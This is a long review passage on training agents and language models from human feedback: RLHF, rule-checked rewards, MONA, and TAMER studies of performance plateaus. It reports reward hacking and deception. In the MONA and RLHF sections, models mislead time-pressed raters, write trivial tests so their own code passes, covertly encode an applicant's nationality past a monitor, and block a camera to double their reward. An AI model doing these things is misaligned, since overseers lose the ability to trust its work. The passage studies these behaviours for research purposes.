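Silver and Sutton's evidence is a set of examples. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, discovered strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more, while a proof checker verified which ones were valid. Both programs had a perfect measure of success. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents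 of this kind never moved beyond such closed problems to open-ended ones, where the right reward is hard to define. They report no experiment comparing raters' judgement with checkable reward on the same agent and task.

For open-ended tasks, they suggest making the reward function a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a number. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, with the combination adjusted according to the user's later satisfaction. The user would no longer have to foresee which advice will help, but would still have to notice when the measurements stop tracking what they want. For example, a runner may be pleased with a rising step count for months before injuring a knee.

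*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, accepts the prediction that agents will learn mainly from long streams of experience but objects to this part of the plan. Feedback can correct a badly chosen reward, but misleading feedback can also make it worse, and an agent that keeps learning then gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Silver and Sutton themselves write that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

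Silver is now acting on the argument. His London laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience and never imitates people, according to Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company.

### Summaries that raters preferred to people's own

An early success of human ratings shows that training by imitation has a lower performance limit than training on human judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts, to which users often add a short summary. They first trained a language model to imitate these summaries, then trained it with a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons, as with the Atari agents. The raters compared pairs of summaries of the same post, some of which were the users' own.

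Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on ratings to the users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users, 43% of the time.

The raters had not written the reference summaries, so the result does not show that the model surpassed its raters at writing, although it is sometimes taken to. The reference summaries were lines that people had added under their own posts, which is a modest standard. As with the backflip, the raters' own preference was also the measure of success. Summaries suit this kind of training because a rater can read the whole post and see what a summary leaves out.

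### When raters cannot check the answer

Four years later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that are harder to check. The model either answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, or wrote programs to solve coding problems. Raters had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The researchers had the correct answers and tests for the programs, so they could measure the raters' mistakes as well as the model's.

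After RLHF, the model was better at convincing raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points in question answering and 18.3 in programming.

A rise of that size in the share of wrong answers that raters accept can make a model look much improved. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If raters now accept 64% of the wrong answers, approval rises to 72%, although the model is still right only half the time. More ratings of the same kind would not correct this, because the model has learned to produce answers that raters are likely to misjudge.

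Wen and colleagues also trained models on a perfect reward, which credited an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness went up, but the raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward didn't depend on how well the model explained its answers, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and many raters marked themselves as unsure. Training on these raters' approval would have given little reward for the improvement in correctness.

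This comes closer than any of the game experiments to showing the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe, because it measures the raters' judgement separately from the agent's performance. The result applies to raters working under time pressure. With an hour for each program, they might have caught many of the errors, so the limit depends on how much time an employer will pay for as well as on what people can understand.

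### Rewards that a program can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek removed the rater from the main part of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first version, R1-Zero, started from a base language model and received no examples of human reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now includes later work, all of R1-Zero's rewards came from rules that checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether code ran correctly, and whether the output had the required format. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American secondary-school pupils, rose from about 16% to over 70% during training. Because no person judged the solutions, no rater could undervalue an unusual one.

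The search problem that holds back environment-only agents was milder here because the base model had already learned much from human text. If it had a 16% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, it would solve a problem at least once in sixteen attempts 94% of the time. In practice some problems are much harder than others, and the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

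Checking the final answer is also a better test of reasoning on some tasks than on others. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand tries. On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning gets the full reward about half the time. Essays and personal advice usually have no correct answer to check against.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, since no rule rewarded readability. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then trained again on rules, including one for consistent language. The last stage of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and brought back preference-based reward models to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

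Answer matching also requires that somebody already know the answer, which matters for the claim about human knowledge. A model can find a new way to reach a known answer and may apply that skill to problems nobody has solved, but answer matching cannot reward it on those problems. Formal proofs avoid this limit because a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody had found before.

By 2026, researchers had documented many cases in which the check itself failed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites studies in which coding agents exploited or rewrote the unit tests (small programs that check other programs) that determined their reward. Some developers replace fixed rules with a second model that judges answers, which extends the approach to more tasks, but agents can learn to exploit these judges too. In either case, as with a fooled human rater, the score can rise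 while the work does not improve. In some studies, models that learned to cheat in real coding environments also began to behave badly in other ways.

### Rewarding an overseer's forecast

One answer to such cheating is to bring human judgement back on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). At every step, the agent takes the action that maximises

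immediate reward + overseer's forecast of how much the action helps later on

and ignores all later reward. The overseer may be a person or a model, and must judge the action without seeing how it turns out. This is close to a TAMER agent with the task's immediate reward added. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to stop an agent from learning plans in which one step prepares a later cheat. Their experiments also measured how well the agents did the work.

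They proved that the MONA agent is optimal if the overseer's forecasts equal the values of an optimal policy. They also proved that if the forecasts equal the returns an expert would get by continuing in their own way, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state. In the earlier example, suppose an expert always chooses action A out of habit but could make the right moves after B. The state after B is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to this expert, so the agent values B at 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and chooses it, while the expert gets 1. An expert who could not make those moves would forecast a return of 0 after B, and the agent would choose A.

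In theory, the agent can therefore outperform the expert's own play, but only by one round of improvement. For a second round, the overseer would have to forecast the returns of the agent's new behaviour, which they may understand less well than their own. The proofs also assume exact forecasts.

### Three tasks in which ordinary training cheats

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises reward over the whole episode. In each task, they gave both agents the same deliberately flawed rewards.

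- **Test-driven development.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a coding problem and then a program that has to pass them. Another model judges whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem.
- **Loan applications.** The same language model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the rewarded decision always follows nationality and agrees with the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
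- **Camera Dropbox.** On a 4 × 4 grid, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward.

The percentages for Camera Dropbox below are from data that Farquhar and colleagues released and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reported.

| Task | Reward that the agents trained on | Performance on the intended task |
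|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Ordinary training higher | MONA clearly higher on separate, high-quality tests |
| Loan applications | Ordinary training above 0.4, MONA about 0.4 | Ordinary training used nationality, MONA did not |
| Camera Dropbox | Ordinary training higher | Intended behaviour in 99.9% of episodes with MONA, 7.7% with ordinary training |

In the coding task, the agent with ordinary training learned to write easy tests for its own code. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. The reward fell by 0.002 for each character of code, so the shorter, wrong program scored slightly higher. The MONA agent had no incentive to write easy tests, because the reward for passing them came a step later. MONA's advantage is most meaningful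 in this task because separate tests directly measured whether the code was correct. But Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn, and much of the improvement may have been a return to skills it already had.

In the loan task, ordinary training taught the model to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary without the monitor detecting it. The model described the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The model trained with MONA made fewer of the decisions that the reward counted as correct, but it did what the designers had asked for.

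Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, were inconclusive. The agents with ordinary training sometimes tried to collude but ended up bidding like the MONA agents.

### How far the overseer has to see

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied the overseer's foresight by computing the value of each state under ideal behaviour, adding random errors and using the result as the forecast. They also varied the agent's horizon from one step, which is MONA, to the full episode.

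With perfect forecasts, the one-step agent did the task as intended. As forecast errors grew, it did so less reliably, and agents had to look further ahead themselves to perform well. Even with large errors, agents with a suitable horizon mostly did the task without cheating, but an agent that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera. Agents without forecasts also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though they cheated less than agents with very inaccurate forecasts.

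The sensitivity to errors probably arises because good and bad moves differ little in value. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so a position one step closer to the goal is worth only 0.01 more. An overseer whose forecasts are off by 0.1 will often rank two neighbouring moves in the wrong order, and a one-step agent relies on those forecasts alone. Human trainers face the same difficulty in long tasks, where a single step makes little visible difference.

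Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could improve their forecasts by asking a research team or opening a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But a bettor who notices the hidden signal in a loan summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve of the cheat. Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on outcomes. They gave each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the summary according to that copy's decision. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, even though it still looked only one step ahead. The reward was grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, but it failed because the measured outcome was not what the designers wanted.

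Farquhar and colleagues agree with Silver and Sutton that relying on human judgement limits an agent's performance. Experts first took AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because an overseer who cannot follow a plan cannot tell whether it is brilliant or harmful. They do not recommend the method for current systems, where they think people can still detect most cheating. Their experiments did not measure the loss, because the designers already knew the best behaviour in each task.

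Their overseer in Camera Dropbox was also unrealistically good, because they calculated its forecasts from the ideal solution. Heath tried a learned overseer, made up of two simple statistical models trained on 512 examples. The models estimated how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes, hardly more than the agent with ordinary training.

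This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had only a single run. The low score may reflect a poor overseer or too little training. The absence of cheating is not reassuring either, because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Training with the learned overseer for the full million steps would show whether the agent learns the task and whether it also learns to exploit the camera.

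## Why the agents stopped improving

In most of the experiments so far, performance levelled off and the researchers guessed at the cause. Testing such a guess requires changing only the suspected cause and seeing whether the final performance changes. Researchers have done this for only some of the possible causes, most often the simplest one, that trainers stop teaching.

### Trainers who slow down or quit

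A TAMER agent stops learning when its trainer stops giving feedback, as most of the 2008 Tetris agents did after the fifth game. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in several TAMER studies, with people giving a lot of feedback early and very little later. If the drop in feedback causes the plateau, anything that keeps people teaching should raise the level at which agents stop improving.

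Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested this with Tetris over the internet in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. The 51 trainers they analysed could teach their agent as often as they liked for seven days. Each agent used TAMER with the richer, 46-number description of the board. One group of trainers saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar graph of the lines cleared in each game so far. A third saw the game and a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty, which the program calculated from the distance between the current board and the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. All the agents learned in the same way, so any difference must have come from how people taught.

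| | Game only | Lines cleared shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Training time, relative to the first group | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Pieces placed in training, relative to the first group | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Feedback signals, relative to the first group | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines per game of the finished agent | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both graphs kept people teaching. But the group that gave almost four times as much feedback produced agents 30% worse than the first group's, while the group that saw the score produced agents 34% better. The abstract presents the second result as an improvement, although neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.24 and p = 0.27). Each finished agent played 20 test games. If all sixteen agents in the first group had been equally good, luck in those games would have caused an error of only about 52 lines in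 their average. Most of the uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes from differences between the trainers' agents.

The learning curves show that the agents made nearly all their progress in the first 600 pieces. The averages then stayed flat while many trainers carried on, one of them for about 20,000 pieces, so a lack of feedback can't have caused the plateau. One weakness in this evidence is that the averages include agents whose trainers had already stopped, held at the level those agents had reached. If a quarter of the trainers were still teaching and each raised their agent's score by 40%, the average would rise by only 10%.

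Competition also kept people training their agents. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, added a Facebook leaderboard and compared four versions of the interface: one with no extra information, one showing the agent's own performance, one showing the leaderboard, and one that also sent trainers messages about it. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* reports that, among 85 participants, competition made trainers more engaged and their agents better. The messages got more people to train for longer but did not improve the agents further. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2017), in *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, also with 85 participants, report that the messages did improve learning, so their effect on learning is uncertain.

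The first of these two reports suggests that some trainers taught a more complex way of playing that suits a different method of scoring the game. An agent can therefore seem to have stopped improving while it is getting better at something the researchers did not measure.

### Agents that misbehave to get attention

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports two other attempts to get more feedback from students training Tetris agents. Some of the researchers suspected that people stop giving feedback once an agent seems good enough. In the first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching, while 30 believed they were criticising a recording and so had no reason to stop when the agent had learned enough. Over 720 pieces, the two groups gave feedback equally often and their agents played equally well. For both measures, the researchers calculated that, given the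 data, no difference was more than four times as probable as a difference.

In the second experiment, the agent played badly on purpose when feedback became rare. For each piece, the program ranked the possible placements by predicted human reward. It then picked one of five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one or the worst. The less feedback the trainer had recently given, the more likely a bad choice became. The program measured recent feedback as a/b, and updated both numbers after every piece:

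a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

This measure reacts quickly. If a trainer has responded to every piece for a while, a and b are both 1.25 and the frequency is 1. After one missed piece, a falls to 0.25 and the frequency to 0.2, so the agent starts to misbehave almost immediately. One response brings the frequency back up to 0.84.

Thirty students trained an agent that misbehaved when neglected, and 19 trained an ordinary one that always took the best-ranked placement. Another 30 trained an agent that misbehaved on a schedule copied from somebody else's session, so that the researchers could separate the effect of bad play itself from the effect of its being a response to neglect. Over all trainers, feedback frequency did not differ significantly. Among those whose agents learned to clear more than ten lines, trainers gave more frequent feedback to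 the agent that reacted to neglect, but this result compares only ten trainers with sixteen and is marginally significant (p < 0.1).

Both kinds of misbehaving agent ended up significantly worse than the ordinary one, even though the researchers tested all of them without the misbehaviour. One possible reason is that trainers became frustrated. Another is that an agent that makes bad moves learns to tell them from each other, when it needs to tell the best few moves from each other.

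Asking people for a different kind of input may work better. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had twenty people help an agent with Mountain Car. Ten judged its last action and ten recommended its next one. Those who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as those who judged them, and their advice was more accurate. The sessions ended when people thought the agent had learned or got tired of helping. The agents also learned from environment reward, and the study was not mainly about how well they drove, so it shows how to keep people involved but not whether the agents would reach a higher level of performance.

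### Standards that move

A trainer who keeps pressing keys may come to mean something different by them. TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of each action in each state is fixed, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in their version of COACH, assume that it depends on the agent's current policy. People trained a virtual dog with signals that ranged from a mild electric shock to treats. The method treats these signals as the action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour:

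advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the example of actions A and B, worth 1 and 7.29, suppose the agent picks B with probability *p*. The value of the state is then 7.29p + (1 − p), and the advantage of B is 6.29(1 − p).

| How often the agent picks B | Advantage of B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.66 | −0.63 |
| 50% | 3.15 | −3.15 |
| 90% | 0.63 | −5.66 |
| 100% | 0 | −6.29 |

B is as good at the end as it was at the beginning, but praise for it has fallen to zero, while criticism of A has grown tenfold.

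A TAMER agent that learns from such a trainer can stop choosing a good move. Suppose it learned early to predict a reward of 3 for good move B and 2 for mediocre move C. The trainer is now used to B and presses the approval key only once each time, which gives a reward of 1. If the agent moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards each new signal, the prediction for B falls from 3 to 2.6, 2.28, 2.02 and 1.82. After four approvals, B ranks below C and the agent switches to C, although the trainer never criticised B. The trainer then punishes C, and the agent goes back to B until the prediction for B falls below the one for C again. In a model built from features of the board, each of these changes also alters the ranking of moves in other positions.

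TAMER's rule of ignoring silence offers some protection, because the agent keeps its old prediction when praise stops completely. Weak praise is still a danger, because the agent doesn't ignore it.

An agent built for fading praise avoids this difficulty, because it treats a signal near zero to mean that nothing needs to change. But it can go wrong with a trainer whose standards are fixed. If the trainer gives +1 for a good move and +0.5 for an acceptable one, the agent treats the +0.5 as a sign that the move is better than its usual play and makes it more often. Zhang and colleagues report that when MacGlashan and colleagues tested several learning methods with simulated feedback, whether a method converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind it assumed. Zhang and colleagues add that the kind of feedback can vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions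 can change it.

These results show that a mismatch can stop an agent from learning, but not that one caused any plateau with human trainers. The closest evidence is from the Duke mazes, where agents did better when the program compared only scores given within five seconds of each other.

### Wrong and inconsistent feedback

The Tetris trainers who saw the uncertainty graph could lower its bars by pressing either key. Li and colleagues suspected that some did this even when they had no opinion about a move, so they simulated the behavior. They took the recorded sessions of the sixteen trainers who had seen only the game and, wherever a trainer had given no feedback, inserted a random approval or disapproval with probability ε. They then trained new agents on the altered records.

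The final score fell as ε rose. At ε = 0.25, the agents' scores and average uncertainty were close to those of the group that had seen the graph. Even at that rate, random signals could make up a large share of the feedback. If a trainer responds to 20 pieces out of 100, a program that responds randomly to a quarter of the other 80 adds 20 signals, so half of all the feedback is random.

The simulation changed only the feedback in the records, so it shows how random feedback affects the final level. It is weaker evidence about what the trainers did, because the researchers tried several values of ε and found one that fitted, and a value of 0.5 matched the agents' uncertainty better after the first 400 pieces.

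In *MTIRL*, Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) directly varied the average accuracy of simulated trainers, from 51% to 100%. An agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff, and it learned from the trainers' feedback instead of environment reward. Each trainer said whether a move was the best one, and was right with a set probability. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times.

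When trainers were right 70% of the time on average, agents with one trainer got about 70% of the way to the best solution, and agents with five trainers got about 90% of the way. Agents with one trainer hardly ever found a completely correct solution until the trainer's accuracy reached about 95%. An example shows why accuracy must be so high. Suppose a route has ten moves, and the agent asks about each one once and remembers the answer. A trainer who is right 70% of the time has only a 3% chance of labeling all ten correctly. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 60%.

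Wrong labels also trapped agents in loops. When average accuracy was below 80%, an agent that never asked again about a move needed almost twice as many training steps as one that asked again when it was unsure. Asking after every move took around ten times as many queries and produced worse routes over most of the accuracy range, because new errors kept overwriting correct answers.

The method of Guo and colleagues combines trainers by weighting them according to an estimate of their accuracy. If one trainer with an accuracy of 90% calls a move wrong and two with 60% call it right, the odds that it is right are

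(0.6 / 0.4)² × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25

which is a probability of 20%. The program sides with the one good trainer, while a majority vote would go the other way. It then lowers its estimate of the two trainers it overruled.

The agent has no score for checking its estimates of each trainer's reliability, so it can only compare the trainers with one another. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. If most trainers share a mistake, the agent gives their feedback more weight each time they agree and learns to ignore the trainer who is right.

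An agent that also receives environment reward can do better. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended Advise to estimate each trainer's accuracy from the agent's own experience as well as the labels. In tests on the small Pac-Man board with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 90%, all eight estimates converged to the true values. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to reverse the labels. When the estimates were instead fixed at 80% for every trainer, agents whose trainer's true accuracy was far from 80% performed much worse.

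All these simulated trainers made independent errors, with the same probability in every state. Real trainers probably make most of their mistakes in states that are hard to judge, so their errors could do more harm at the same average accuracy.

### Good actions that the trainer cannot rank

Even a careful, consistent trainer may be unable to tell a good move from a better one. The clearest evidence comes from the language models, which gave more correct answers after training on a perfect reward but not after training on raters' approval.

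No comparable test exists for the games. Some Tetris trainers saw how many lines each game had cleared, so they could check their teaching against results, as Dellacherie did when he tuned his rule by hand. Their agents' higher average could be because this information improved the trainers' judgement, but it fits equally well with the researchers' explanation that the graph kept people's attention on the score.

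### Weak models and narrow exploration

The sixteen agents taught without any graph cleared 926.5 lines per game on average, about fourteen times the 66 lines of the 2008 agents. This supports Knox and Stone's anecdotal report that a richer description of the board raised the plateau. The comparison is imperfect because these trainers had up to a week to train, and the researchers measured the finished agents instead of the scores during training. Still, the new agents reached their level within about 600 pieces, or ten minutes at one piece per second, so extra time is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

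Even the better model has limits, which may explain why deliberate bad play did so much harm. Knox and colleagues suggest that a simple model can become less accurate about good moves when it has to fit more bad ones. Suppose the model predicts reward from the number of holes alone, as a weight multiplied by the number of new holes. The trainer presses the disapproval key once for any bad move. If the agent has only seen a move that creates one hole, the best weight is −1. Now it also tries a move that creates six holes, which gets the same single press. The weight that minimises the squared error over both is

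−(1 + 6) / (1 + 36) = −0.19

The model now gives only a small penalty to a placement that leaves one hole. If it also gave that placement 0.3 for some other feature, the agent would choose it over a move that scores 0, though it would have rejected the placement before.

This experiment is also the best evidence on whether TAMER agents explore too little by always taking the best-ranked action. Agents that sometimes took lower-ranked moves learned less. This is evidence against adding bad moves at random, but not against deliberately trying moves the agent has little information about. Knox and colleagues distinguish their agent's misbehaviour from exploration because the misbehaviour was meant to influence the trainer. Exploration matters in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

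Teaching produced uneven results in the same study. Of the 79 agents, 23 cleared at most one line per game after 720 pieces, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20. An average describes almost none of these agents, and a flat average can hide that some agents failed while others were still improving.

### Sessions that end after minutes

The week-long study makes it unlikely that short sessions caused the plateau in Tetris. Short sessions may have limited agents in the Duke mazes, where those taught by the best trainers got further when they practised for another 50 minutes after the original session. The Bowling agents had only fifteen minutes, which was too short to show where they would level off.

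### Causes and cases

In the table, "shown" means researchers changed or directly measured the factor and found that it limited the agents. "Ruled out" means the design excluded the factor or performance stayed flat without it. "Plausible" covers everything in between. The last row adds the two failures in which agents gained reward without doing the task, by circling in the maze and by exploiting errors in a reward model.

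| Cause | Tetris | Maze, far-sighted agents | Ball-in-a-cup, corrections only | Duke mazes | Atari, comparisons | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer slows down or quits | Plausible in 2008, ruled out in 2015 | Ruled out | Shown | Plausible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Standards move | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Ruled out | Plausible |
| Random errors in feedback | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Shown in one game | Plausible |
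| Trainer cannot rank good actions | Plausible | Ruled out | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Shown |
| Model or learning rule too weak | Plausible | Ruled out | Ruled out | Plausible | Plausible | Ruled out |
| Too little exploration | Plausible | Ruled out | Plausible | Plausible | Shown | Plausible |
| Session ends after minutes | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Shown | Ruled out | Ruled out |
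| Agent exploits the signal | Ruled out | Shown | Ruled out | Plausible | Shown | Shown |

In the maze, neither short sessions nor tired trainers explain the failure, because agents with different discount factors had equally long sessions and trainers from the same pool, and only the far-sighted ones failed. In the Atari games, moving standards cannot be the main cause, because agents trained by a program with a fixed standard also fell short of agents trained on the score. The ball-in-a-cup robot reached a better level with the same model once the smaller cup kept its trainers correcting it, so the model was not what had stopped it improving. Among the tasks researchers have studied longest, Tetris has the most "plausible" marks because nobody has tested the trainers' judgement and the learning method separately.

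### Separating a ceiling from a halted session

One experiment could do this for Tetris. A person trains an agent until its score has been flat for, say, 200 pieces. Because the agent is a program, the researchers can then copy it and continue with each copy in a different way:

1. Nobody gives the first copy any more feedback.
2. The same trainer continues with the second copy for a fixed number of pieces and cannot stop early.
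3. A program with much better judgement trains the third copy. It responds to as many pieces as the trainer did in the second condition and uses the same two keys.

If the second copy improves, the session stopped too early. If the second stays flat and the third improves, the trainer's judgement was limiting the agent. If neither improves, the limit is in the model or the way it learns, and better teaching of this kind would not help. Comparing copies of the same agent also removes most of the variation between trainers that made the 2015 results less clear.

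The program could use the weights that cross-entropy search found, which play far better than any trainer's agent but still not perfectly. On a board small enough to compute the optimal policy, the simulated trainer could have perfect judgement. Knox and colleagues suggest that the ideal feedback for a TAMER agent might be a signal after every action equal to the return that an optimal player would expect from there. A fourth copy could receive this richer signal, which would show how much the agent loses because a trainer has only two keys.

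Knox and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no new trainers. Researchers would keep the moves from old sessions, replace each person's feedback with that of a fixed program, and train new agents on this data. If the new agents play much better, the feedback was the problem. If they don't, either the moves contained too little information or the model could not learn from them. Li and colleagues recorded the data this test requires in their 2015 study, including the boards, moves and signals of all 51 trainers.
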